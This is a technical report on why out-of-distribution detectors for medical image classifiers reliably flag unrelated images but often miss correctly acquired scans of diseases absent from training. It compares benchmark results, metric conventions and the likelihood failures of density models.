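# Why medical imaging detectors catch foreign images but miss unseen diseases

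## What an out-of-distribution detector does

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs unlike the data a model was trained on, for which the model's output may be unreliable or meaningless. In medical imaging, the model is often a classifier, a neural network that takes an X-ray, a retinal photograph or a microscope slide and returns a diagnosis from a fixed list. Developers can add a detector to withhold images the classifier should not diagnose and send them to a clinician. Such detectors usually catch images unrelated to the task, but they often miss correctly taken scans of a disease that is not on the list.

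In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on frontal chest X-rays from a public US National Institutes of Health collection, which labels 14 findings. They used ten of these findings for training and held back four: enlarged heart, nodule, mass and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). Suppose the classifier receives four images: a photo of a cat, an X-ray of a wrist, a chest X-ray taken from the side, and a frontal chest X-ray of a patient with pneumothorax. The last image is sharp, correctly positioned and ordinary except for the diagnosis, for which the classifier has no output.

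The classifier will return a result for all four. In the most common design, the network's last layer produces one number per label and rescales the ten numbers into probabilities that add up to 100%, even when none of the labels is right. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* that a model with a fixed set of diagnoses is "forced to assign one of the predefined labels". Some chest X-ray classifiers instead return ten separate yes-or-no probabilities, because one patient can have several findings at once. All ten can be low, but a doctor will read that as a film without any of the ten findings, quite possibly a healthy one, which is also wrong for the patient with pneumothorax.

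A detector adds the missing option, which *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes as the ability to say "I don't know" and hand control to a human expert. A scoring function turns the image into a single number, the detector score. The detector then compares that score with a threshold and either accepts the image or flags it. In this report, a higher score always means a more abnormal image, although some papers use low scores to mark suspicious images.

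Developers can't list in advance every strange image a hospital will produce, so they often set the detector's threshold using only in-distribution images, meaning images from the same kind of patients, equipment and diagnoses as the training data. Kahya and colleagues follow the usual practice and set it so that 95% of those images pass. At that threshold, a department that reads 400 ordinary chest films a day will see about 20 of them wrongly flagged, even if no OOD image turns up. Cao and colleagues instead calibrated their detectors on a mixture of in-distribution and OOD images. They tested on different kinds of OOD image from those used for calibration, because a detector tuned on handwritten digits and tested on more handwritten digits would look better than it is. For the unrelated images in the chest X-ray test, they had 14 groups, drew three at random for calibration and tested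 on the rest.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so how well the detector separates unfamiliar films from ordinary ones depends on the score. If the pneumothorax film scores lower than most ordinary films, any threshold low enough to catch it will also flag most ordinary films.

### Where the score comes from

Confidence scores come from the classifier's own output. The simplest is the highest class probability. If the classifier's top label has a probability of only 30%, the detector treats the image as suspect. This takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already produces the probabilities. It assumes that unfamiliar images produce less confident outputs.

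Distance scores use the features, the numbers that the network computes to represent an image before assigning a label. The detector compares the new image's features with those of the training images, for instance by measuring their distance from the nearest neighbours or from the centre of each class. Hong and colleagues justify this approach by noting that an image far from the training data can still receive a high class probability. Distance scores can work only if the features capture whatever is unusual about the image.

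Density and reconstruction scores usually come from a separate model trained on the same images without their diagnoses. A density model estimates how probable an image is. A reconstruction model compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and the reconstruction error is the score. A model trained only on chest films should rebuild chest films well and photos of cats badly. The separate model takes extra time to train, but it also works when the main task isn't classification.

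Some methods combine these sources, and others change the training. In outlier exposure, for example, the model is also trained on examples labelled as outside its known classes.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Suppose a detector scores ten images. Five are ordinary frontal chest films with findings from the list, and they score 10, 15, 20, 30 and 55. The other five are OOD. The two pneumothorax films score 18 and 40, the sideways chest view scores 60, the wrist scores 80 and the cat scores 95.

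AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD image scores as more abnormal than a random in-distribution one. Pairing each of the five OOD images with each of the five ordinary films gives 25 pairs, and a pair is correct if the OOD image scores higher. The cat, the wrist and the sideways view each outscore all five ordinary films, which gives 15 correct pairs. The pneumothorax film that scored 40 outscores four ordinary films, and the one that scored 18 outscores two. The total is 21 of 25, an AUROC of 84%, where guessing would give 50% and a perfect detector 100%. With only the cat and the wrist as OOD images, the same detector reaches 100%. With only the two pneumothorax films, it gets 6 pairs of 10, or 60%. The AUROC therefore depends heavily on which OOD images the tester includes.

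FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so lower is better. With only five images in each group, 95% has to mean all five. If the in-distribution images count as positives, the threshold must sit just above 55 to accept every ordinary film. The detector then also accepts both pneumothorax films, which are 2 of the 5 OOD images, so the FPR@95 is 40%. If a tester counts the OOD images as positives instead, the threshold must drop just below 18 to catch all five. The detector then flags the ordinary films at 20, 30 and 55, so the FPR@95 is 60%.

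Papers differ on which images they count as positive. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a standard benchmark built on natural photographs, counts in-distribution images as positive, while its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts out-of-distribution (OOD) images as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), which extends the benchmark to medical images, also counts OOD images as positive, yet it describes FPR@95 as the error rate when 95% of the in-distribution data are classified correctly. AUROC stays the same under either convention as long as the score's direction is reversed too. FPR@95 does not, so anyone comparing it across papers needs to check whether it measures missed OOD images or false alarms on in-distribution ones.

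### Rival names for what can go wrong

It is hard to say how different an image must be to count as OOD. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the example of changes in brightness, where no natural line separates a dim image from an OOD one. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, offers a more practical definition: OOD images are those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". By that definition, whether an image is OOD depends partly on what the developers want. A hospital might want its classifier to handle sideways views, or it might want them all rejected.

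Cao and colleagues sort OOD images by the mistake that lets them reach the model. Use-case 1 covers inputs unrelated to the task, such as the cat and the wrist. Use-case 2 covers incorrectly prepared images, such as the sideways view, a blurred or low-contrast film, or an image acquired under a changed protocol. Use-case 3 covers kinds of images that the training data left out, such as the pneumothorax film.

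OpenOOD divides its test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. In the first version, Yang and colleagues define near-OOD images as those that differ from the training data only in what they depict (semantic shift), and far-OOD images as those that also differ plainly in style (covariate shift). For a classifier trained on small photos of planes, birds and trucks, photos of other objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. A change of style alone does not make an image OOD, so Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photo of a dog as in-distribution if dogs are a training class.

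Hong and colleagues argue that the division into semantic and covariate shift fits medicine badly. In their example, an X-ray classifier trained to recognize lung opacity receives a chest X-ray with poor contrast and a slice from a CT scan, both from patients with that finding. Both images would count as covariate shift because the classifier knows the diagnosis, yet it has a fair chance of classifying the X-ray correctly and almost none with the CT slice. They therefore add a third category, contextual shift, for the wrong type of scan, the wrong part of the body and non-medical pictures. Semantic shift still means a new class. Covariate shift covers changes in imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group, such as a child's chest X-ray given to a model trained on adults.

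Gutbrod and colleagues considered this scheme but returned to the near/far distinction, because they think the scheme misses some semantic shifts, such as those between species. They added the rule that a change of context counts as near-OOD if it is large enough to make unreliable classification likely. For example, one of their classifiers detects Alzheimer's disease in T1-weighted brain MRI scans. CT scans of the same people are near-OOD for it, whereas T2-weighted scans, which use a different MRI setting, count as covariate-shifted in-distribution data. But they also equate Cao's use-case 1 with far-OOD, and Cao's example of use-case 1 is an MRI scan given to an X-ray model. A CT slice given to an X-ray classifier is therefore near-OOD under the context rule but far-OOD under Cao's use-case 1.

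| Image given to the chest X-ray classifier | Cao and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Gutbrod and colleagues | Name used from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo | Use-case 1 | Contextual | Far-OOD | Foreign image |
| Wrist X-ray | Use-case 1 | Contextual | Far-OOD | Foreign image |
| Chest CT, known finding | Use-case 1 | Contextual | Near-OOD | Foreign image |
| Sideways chest view | Use-case 2 | Covariate | Covariate-shifted in-distribution | Acquisition shift |
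| Frontal film, pneumothorax | Use-case 3 | Semantic | Near-OOD | Unseen disease |

Other papers define these categories differently. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) labels side-view images as near-OOD for a frontal chest X-ray classifier, and cross-sectional scans of the retina as near-OOD for a model trained on retinal photographs. It places classes withheld from training in a separate level, "novel classes", which it ranks as the most challenging. Under these definitions, a good near-OOD result is not evidence of how well a detector catches unseen diseases.

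### When "near" just means "hard"

A worse problem with the word "near" is that it suggests similarity, while Zhang and colleagues treat near and far as equivalent to hard and easy. They grouped the test sets for their smaller photo collections by content. For ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied categories, they judged similarity too ambiguous to define, so they sorted the test sets by how well detectors performed on them. They then cite the large margin between near and far scores as a sign that the two groups differ in difficulty. Sorting by performance made such a margin almost inevitable. The margin does suggest that different detectors perform poorly on the same test sets, but it cannot show that similarity is the reason.

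Later papers differ on whether detection difficulty or similarity defines the groups. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) correctly reports that detection difficulty defines the ImageNet groups. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes OpenOOD's groups in general as based on similarity. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens et al., 2020) had already combined the two ideas by introducing a score that measures detection difficulty by capturing the similarity of the two datasets.

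Medical work also labels OOD data by how easy it is to detect. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) studied tables of intensive-care records and made OOD sets either by splitting one database on a trait such as age or by bringing in a different database. It called the second kind far-OOD because it "appears to be easier" to identify, then concluded that far-OOD detection looks nearly solved while near-OOD detection remains open. The result is still informative without these labels, because it shows that detectors could tell two databases apart but mostly could not tell older patients from younger ones within a database.

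Labelling datasets near or far by similarity alone is useful because we can then test whether the labels predict how hard each dataset is to detect. Kahya and colleagues sorted tumours by pathology for a lung cancer classifier. Their near-OOD sets are glandular cancers of other organs, which look almost identical under the microscope, and their far-OOD sets are biologically distinct tumours. Their detector nevertheless did better on a near set of colon cancers (AUROC 98.7%) than on a far set of uterine cancers (93.7%).

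This report groups images by what they contain and how they were acquired, not by how detectors scored them, so a test could refute the claim that detectors miss unseen diseases more often than foreign images. A foreign image is unrelated to the task: a natural photo, an image of another organ or another type of scan. An unseen disease is a correctly acquired image of the right body part that shows a disease or subtype absent from the training labels. An acquisition shift changes the scanner, stain, site or protocol, including the imaging view, but not the diagnosis. Whether it also makes the image OOD depends on whether the classifier can still classify it. The report uses "far-OOD" for foreign images and "near-OOD" for unseen diseases only where a paper's images fit these definitions.

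## How large the gap is in tests

The earlier pneumothorax example comes from a benchmark by Cao and colleagues, in which detectors did no better than guessing on similar X-rays. The benchmark has four evaluations, each built around a classifier for one type of image: frontal chest X-rays, side-view chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and microscope images of lymph nodes. The simplest detector compared an image's raw pixels with those of training images. Others used the classifier's confidence or its features, and several used autoencoders, which are models that learn to reconstruct images. Each test set contained as many OOD images as in-distribution ones, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

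Except on the lymph-node images, many detectors performed adequately on foreign images, such as photos and handwritten digits, and on incorrectly prepared ones. To test detection of unseen diseases, researchers held back the same four conditions in both chest X-ray evaluations. In each trial, they calibrated the detectors on one condition and tested them on the other three. No detector was significantly more accurate than chance in either evaluation.

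Low accuracy can come from a badly placed threshold or a useless score. The autoencoder's features suggest that the threshold was not the main problem here. When Cao and colleagues plotted those features in two dimensions, foreign images separated easily from the training films, but films with the held-out diseases were mixed in with the training films.

The other two evaluations provide less evidence about unseen diseases. The lymph-node evaluation didn't include any because of a lack of data. The retinal classifier was for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and its unseen-disease images came from a collection made for glaucoma research. Cao and colleagues describe unseen diseases as difficult for every detector they tried, but they report chance-level results only for the chest X-rays.

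### Chest X-rays

Their results appeared mainly as charts. A year later, Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021) reported exact AUROCs in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, after running the same detectors on photos and chest X-rays. For the photo test, they trained a classifier on CIFAR10, which contains small photos in ten classes such as planes and dogs, and used pictures of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) as OOD images. For the X-ray test, they used CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, in two settings. In the first, they gave X-rays of patients with fractures to a classifier that separates enlarged hearts from pneumothorax. In the second, they gave X-rays with fractures or pneumonia to a classifier that separates lung opacity from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They used only X-rays in which the known and held-out findings did not occur together.

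Every detector except DUQ, which was unstable in training, scored an AUROC between 94% and 99% on the house numbers. On the unseen findings, most scores fell to between 45% and 70%. The detector that uses the highest class probability, for example, scored 94% on house numbers, 68% in the first X-ray setting and 46% in the second. A score below 50% means the detector tended to rate films with unseen findings as more normal than films with findings the classifier was trained on.

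Mahalanobis distance fell furthest in the first setting. This score measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, scaling each direction by how much the training data vary along it. As a single model it was the best detector on photos, at 98%, but it reached only 58% and 53% on the X-rays. Berger and colleagues first suspected the number of features, which was about 400,000 in the relevant layer of the X-ray network and about 41,000 in that of the photo network. But cutting the number made the result slightly worse. A plot of the features offered a better explanation by showing that the fracture films overlapped heavily with the two known classes.

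Some of the drop may come from the change of task rather than from how close the unseen findings were to the known ones. The X-ray classifiers had a different architecture from the photo classifier, were less accurate on their own task (89% and 76%, against 95%), and were never given a foreign image.

One detector, ODIN, held up much better, with an AUROC of 84% in the first X-ray setting and 86% in the second. ODIN (short for "Out-of-Distribution Detector for Neural Networks") runs the classifier twice. After the first run, it works out for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the probability of the top class. It then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the helpful direction:

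$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $p_{\max}(x)$ is its highest class probability, and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image. The detector runs the classifier again on $\tilde{x}$ and uses the new highest class probability as its confidence score. The method relies on this small change raising confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

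ODIN also divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. Berger and colleagues tested the two steps separately and found that the nudge produced nearly all the improvement. The nudge alone gave 84% and 86%, while temperature alone gave 68% and 44%, no better than the plain class probability. The nudge also made the classifier almost certain about every film. This does not affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but a hospital has to pick a threshold, and that is hard when all the scores are close to 100%. A moderate temperature spread them out again.

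Berger's result for ODIN holds for two combinations of findings from one collection, but it has not carried over to two other benchmarks. Cao and colleagues included ODIN in theirs, where no detector beat chance on the held-out chest conditions. In the medical benchmark OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 54% for ODIN on near-OOD images.

*CLASP* (Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues, 2026) tests the same detector on foreign images and unseen diseases, which removes the main weakness of Berger's comparison. The researchers treated chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia as in-distribution. They used natural photos as foreign images and chest X-rays with other findings as unseen diseases, and they also tested children's chest X-rays. The two collections of adult X-rays overlap, so the researchers removed duplicates to prevent any X-ray from counting as both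 known and unseen.

CLASP, their detector, uses a network pretrained on medical images and text, and computes a Mahalanobis distance from a combination of image features and text-matching scores. Its AUROC was 100% on the photos and between 96% and nearly 100% on the children's films, but only 57% to 66% on the unseen findings, depending on the pretrained network and the text prompts. None of the seven other detectors in the comparison exceeded 66% on those findings. The children's films are also chest X-rays, and the patients may have the same diagnoses as the adults. The detector can therefore pick up changes such as body size within the same type of image, but it detects new findings poorly.

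Islam and colleagues report that CLASP would have to flag at least 85% of ordinary films to catch 95% of the films with unseen findings. At that rate, a department that reads 400 ordinary chest films a day would have to send about 340 of them for review. CLASP could catch 95% of the photos without flagging any ordinary films.

### Tumour cells, brain scans and surgical video

Outside chest X-rays, the gap varies much more. OpenMIBOOD covers 14 datasets and 24 detectors that work on a trained classifier without retraining it. It has three parts, each named after the dataset that supplies its in-distribution images. Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the detectors' settings on samples from the near-OOD datasets. A hospital would not normally have examples of the diseases its classifier will miss, so the near-OOD scores are, if anything, too high.

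In the MIDOG part, the classifier labels tiny crops from tumour slides as a dividing cell, a look-alike or neither. The near-OOD crops come from other tumour types, some of them in dogs, and most also differ in scanner or laboratory. The far-OOD crops show cells from the cervix and the breast, prepared with different stains. Mahalanobis distance scored 63% on the near sets and 91% on the far sets, while the highest class probability scored 56% and 81%. All 24 detectors did better on the far sets. The near sets match the definition of an unseen disease only loosely, because the classifier's labels may still apply to cells from a new tumour type.

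One detector did well on both near and far OOD images, scoring 92% and 100%. It combines Mahalanobis distances computed at several depths of the network. But it learns how to weight the depths from examples of OOD images, and Gutbrod and colleagues attribute much of its success to differences in scanner and staining rather than disease.

The OASIS-3 part uses the brain MRI classifier for Alzheimer's disease. The gap almost disappears for detectors that use features, such as Mahalanobis distance, which scored 96% near and 100% far. It remains wide for the highest class probability, which scored 54% near and 78% far. The near sets contain stroke lesions and gliomas (a type of brain tumour) from other datasets, as well as CT scans of the OASIS-3 patients. CT is another type of scan, so those images count as foreign under the definitions used here, and the near average does not measure only unseen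 diseases.

*CLASP* includes a cleaner version of the tumour test, with healthy brain MRI scans as in-distribution and scans with gliomas as OOD. Its detector reached an AUROC of nearly 100% with both pretrained networks. A Mahalanobis distance on the image features alone reached 52% with one network and 73% with the other, so success depended on the detector as well as on the tumours. The healthy and glioma scans also came from different datasets, so it is unclear how much of the separation was due to disease.

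In the PhaKIR part, 19 of the 24 detectors scored higher on the near-OOD sets than on the far-OOD ones, so the gap is reversed for most detectors. The classifier identifies the surgical instrument visible in a video of gallbladder surgery. The near-OOD frames show unfamiliar instruments, and the far-OOD frames show polyps in the bowel or cataract operations on the eye. Mahalanobis distance reached 76% near and 51% far, and the highest class probability reached 50% near and 33% far. PhaKIR includes no unseen disease, so it does not contradict the chest X-ray results, but it shows that detectors can miss foreign images badly. They did so here partly because the classifier has a "No-Instrument" class, and it assigned bowel images to that class with more confidence than it had in its predictions on in-distribution frames.

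Half of the 24 detectors had an average score below about 57% across the near sets of all three parts. The best detector that did not learn from OOD examples averaged 81%.

Newer detectors have raised these numbers. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) presents PRISM, which combines features from shallow and deep layers into one description of the image and measures how unusual that description is. PRISM needs no OOD examples and reached a mean AUROC of 94.9% on OpenMIBOOD, compared with 84.1% for a refined version of Mahalanobis distance. That mean gives equal weight to near, far and "extreme" test sets. Krumpl and colleagues added the extreme group, which contains images such as natural photos and textures.

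On MIDOG, PRISM averaged 92.0% over the three groups. Its near score must therefore be at least 76%, which is what it would be if PRISM scored 100% on both the far and the extreme sets, because (76 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 92. That is a clear improvement on the 63% that Gutbrod and colleagues measured for Mahalanobis distance, but PRISM's near score could still be up to 24 points below its far and extreme scores.

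For CT, Gutbrod and colleagues point to the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge. Its in-distribution images are brain MRI scans of healthy adults and CT scans of patients over 50 referred for colonoscopy. The test images include artificial corruptions and unseen medical conditions. Detectors' performance varied greatly between types of anomaly, and none was robust enough for immediate clinical use.

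### Whole slides of lung and brain tumours

Kahya and colleagues graded their test sets by distance more finely than most studies do. Their detector, ZIO, screens slides for a classifier that separates the two most common forms of lung cancer. For each form, ZIO builds a reference point from a text description and a single example slide. It then scores a new slide by its similarity to the closest reference point. The features come from a network pretrained on pathology images and text.

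By the paper's own labels, the gap is small. When ZIO works from one summary of the whole slide, its AUROC averages 96.5% over the four far-OOD sets and 96.8% over the eight near-OOD sets. When it works from small patches of the slide, it averages 97.0% on the far sets and 90.9% on the near sets. But the near sets contain cancers of other organs, so for a lung classifier both groups are foreign images.

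A separate test covers the unseen diseases, and all its slides show lung tissue. ZIO scored between 97% and 98% on benign conditions such as inflammation and fibrosis, and 87% on rare lung cancers such as small-cell carcinoma. The five strongest competing detectors scored between 69% and 80% on the rare cancers and between 50% and 82% on the benign conditions, so the rare cancers were not consistently the hardest group for them. The unseen slides came from different archives than the known ones, which could have helped any of these detectors.

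A further test, on brain tumours, is the best evidence against a general rule that detectors miss unseen diseases. Kahya and colleagues treated seven rare tumour types as known and the other 118 types in the same archive as unseen. Using whole-slide summaries, ZIO reached an AUROC of 93% on the full set of unseen types, and 97% on a subset of 15 types of meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. All the slides came from one archive, so a difference between archives cannot explain this. But with the threshold set to pass 95% of the known tumours, 28% of the slides with unseen types also passed. When ZIO worked from patches, its AUROC on the full set dropped to 75%, and 71% of the slides with unseen types passed.

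The table gives AUROCs, in per cent, for detectors tested on both foreign images and unseen diseases. The figures from Berger and colleagues come from separate photo and X-ray classifiers. Kahya and colleagues used lung cancer slides from one archive for the foreign-image test and from another for the unseen-disease test.

| Test | Detector | Foreign images | Unseen diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, photos and chest X-rays | Highest class probability | 94 | 46–68 |
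| Berger and colleagues, photos and chest X-rays | Mahalanobis distance | 98 | 53–58 |
| Berger and colleagues, photos and chest X-rays | ODIN | 96 | 84–86 |
| Islam and colleagues, chest X-rays | CLASP | 100 | 57–66 |
| Gutbrod and colleagues, tumour cells (MIDOG) | Mahalanobis distance | 91 | 63 |
| Gutbrod and colleagues, brain MRI (OASIS-3) | Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 96 (includes CT scans) |
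| Gutbrod and colleagues, surgical video (PhaKIR) | Mahalanobis distance | 51 | 76 (instruments, not diseases) |
| Kahya and colleagues, lung slides | Mahalanobis distance | 91–95 | 72–80 |
| Kahya and colleagues, lung slides | ZIO | 94–99 | 87–98 |

The widest gaps in the table, of 40 points or more, are all in chest X-ray rows, although ODIN's gap there is only 10 to 12 points. In the chest X-ray tests, the known and unseen films came from the same collection or from overlapping ones. In the brain MRI row, where the gap is only 4 points, the images of unseen diseases came from other datasets, so differences between scanners may have made them easier to detect. The brain tumour test, whose images all came from a single archive, does not fit this pattern, so a shared source cannot fully explain the misses.

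### Ordinary photographs

The same difficulty appears in photos of everyday objects. Most test sets for photo classifiers take their OOD images from other sources, and a detector may react to the change of source. To avoid this, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set, 50,000 photos that researchers normally use as in-distribution data. An earlier relabelling project had assigned none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Two annotators examined each of these photos using reverse image search, an AI-generated description and pictures of similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They kept 655 photos of objects they could name that belong to none of the classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

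Rozumnyi and colleagues then took one strong classifier and chose the best of 21 detectors separately for each test set. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution photos, the best detector for each set accepted 1.2% of a set of plant photos, 16.9% of NINCO (which its makers had checked by hand for stray in-distribution images) and 65.0% of the 655 new photos. The corresponding AUROCs were 99.8%, 96.7% and 84.2%. Using larger or smaller classifiers changed the results little, and the best of the eight they tested still accepted 64.4% of the new photos.

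With only 655 photos, chance could move these percentages by up to about 4 points either way, which is small compared with the difference from the other test sets. Selection matters more, because the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already missed every one of these photos. The set therefore contains the objects that are easiest to confuse with a known class, and its results overstate how often a detector would miss an average unfamiliar object.

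The new photos can be told apart from the known classes, however. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested networks that match photos to written names, and gave them extra names for objects outside the 1,000 classes. When a language model supplied plausible look-alikes for every class, the best network still accepted 51% of the new photos. With the correct names of the unlisted objects, the same network accepted only 6%.

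## Why foreign images are usually caught, and when they are not

A photo of a cat differs from a chest X-ray in brightness, colour, edges and texture across almost the whole image. A small tumour may change only one percent of the X-ray. A detector that reduces the whole image to one number therefore has far more evidence of a foreign image than of a small tumour. How much more depends on how it combines the evidence from different parts of the image.

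### Many small differences against one large one

Suppose a detector divides each image into a 14 by 14 grid, scores each of the 196 patches for how abnormal it looks, and averages the scores to get the detector score. In ordinary images, the patch scores are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Averaging the 196 patch scores cancels most of their random variation, leaving the average with a standard deviation of 1/√196, or about 0.071. If every patch in a foreign image scores 0.2 higher than usual, no single patch looks suspicious, because ordinary patches vary by much more than that. But the average also rises by 0.2, which is 2.8 of its standard deviations. A lesion that raises two patches by 3 each is much more conspicuous in those patches, but it raises the average by only 6/196, or 0.43 standard deviations.

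For two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie $d$ standard deviations apart,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random images, and the difference between two independent scores varies √2 times as much as either score alone. The foreign image, with $d = 2.8$, gives an AUROC of about 98%. The lesion, with $d = 0.43$, gives about 62%.

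The result changes if the detector uses the score of the most abnormal patch instead of the average score. Among 196 ordinary patches, the highest score is typically about 2.7 by chance. Adding 0.2 to every patch's score raises that maximum only to about 2.9, whereas two patches scoring around 3 will often exceed it.

| Detector score | Image | AUROC | Share caught when 95% of ordinary images pass |
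|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all patches | Foreign, +0.2 everywhere | 98% | 88% |
| Average of all patches | Lesion, +3 in two patches | 62% | 11% |
| Most abnormal patch | Foreign, +0.2 everywhere | 64% | 10% |
| Most abnormal patch | Lesion, +3 in two patches | 87% | 56% |

Some medical detectors do average this way. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, score a CT scan patch by patch and then average over all its voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Using the maximum patch score instead isn't a complete remedy, because a pacemaker or a scratch on the film can also produce one very abnormal patch. The example also assumes that the patch scores respond strongly to the lesion, and if they don't, no way of combining them will help.

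Assuming that patches are independent also makes detection look easier than it is. An overexposed film is brighter in every patch, and averaging cannot cancel variation that all the patches share. If every pair of patches had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.32 instead of 0.071, and the AUROC would fall to 67% for the foreign image and 53% for the lesion. Real foreign images can still stand out because they usually differ by much more than 0.2 per patch. With a shift of 1 in every patch, the AUROC would be about 99%.

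### Foreign images that score as normal

A large difference helps only if it pushes the score in the right direction. In density models, which estimate how probable an image is, it can do the opposite. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such models on the small photos of CIFAR10 and tested them on house numbers. Their main model was a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image into random-looking noise through a chain of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the flow can compute an exact probability density for any image $x$:

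$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $f(x)$ is the noise the flow makes from the image, and $p_Z$ is the bell-curve density that this noise should follow. The last term corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the image. The result is the image's log-likelihood, and a detector based on it flags images with low values.

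Nalisnick and colleagues expressed likelihood as the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Under the flow, new CIFAR10 photos took 3.46 bits per value and images of house numbers took 2.39. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit saved doubles the density. Plain images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits per value.

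A flow built to keep the stretching term constant also failed, even though that term had given the house numbers their higher density and so seemed at first to be the cause. Two other types of density model and an average of five flows failed too. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher density to CIFAR10 photos, so the failure occurred in only one direction.

### Why simple images score well

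Part of the explanation doesn't involve neural networks. If a bell curve is fitted to widely spread training values, new values with the same mean but less variation will score higher on average than the training values, because they lie closer to the peak. Nalisnick and colleagues found this pattern in their data: house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR10 photos but vary less, so the set "sits inside of" the photo set. For the flow with the constant stretching term, they derived an approximation that predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever weights the flow learns. Making the photos greyer, which reduces their variation, also raised their likelihood.

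The effect extends well beyond house numbers. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) started with images of random noise and simplified them in steps by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, until each image was a single flat colour. The likelihood rose as the images became simpler. They then measured each image's complexity by its size after lossless compression, for example as a PNG. For models trained on CIFAR10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9. Compressed size alone would therefore have sorted the images about as well as the density model did.

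*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) traced the error mainly to the background. The model was trained on small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the foreign images were handwritten digits, which have more empty black space. Black pixels are easy to predict, so they dominated the likelihood. An image's share of black pixels correlated with its likelihood at 0.85, and the AUROC for detecting the digits was only 9%.

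Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, put these observations into one equation. If images come from a distribution $Q$ and the model is $P_\theta$, the average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - \mathbb{H}(Q)$$

The first term, the KL divergence, measures how badly the model fits these images, which is the information a detector needs. The second, the entropy, measures how varied and unpredictable the images themselves are. The model can fit a simple set of images badly and still give them a good score because their entropy is low.

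Results from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two terms, unfamiliarity and complexity. A flow trained on images of house numbers encoded such images at 2.06 bits per value, while a flow trained on CIFAR10 photos encoded them at 2.39, so unfamiliarity added about 0.33 bits. The photo-trained flow used 3.46 bits per value for CIFAR10 photos, which is 1.41 more than the flow trained on house numbers used for house numbers. This difference in complexity was about four times the increase from unfamiliarity.

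Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that even a perfect model of the training data could fail in this way. They also discuss a strong counterargument from earlier work. If the two sets of images do not overlap at all, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero, and the detector would catch them all. Real models don't do this, so poor fit is probably part of the problem. One example of poor fit comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), who found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, and those relations are much the same in pictures of any subject.

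Although the model assigns high likelihood to house numbers, it never produces them when asked to generate images. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain this by distinguishing density from probability, which is density multiplied by volume. Suppose a model puts 0.1% of its probability into a region 10,000 times smaller than the region that holds the rest. The density there is about ten times higher, but only one generated image in a thousand would come from it. Simple images can occupy tiny regions because they have few independent ways to vary. Kamkari and colleagues found the same failure in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Their detector accepts an image only if its likelihood is high and the model's density around it extends in many directions.

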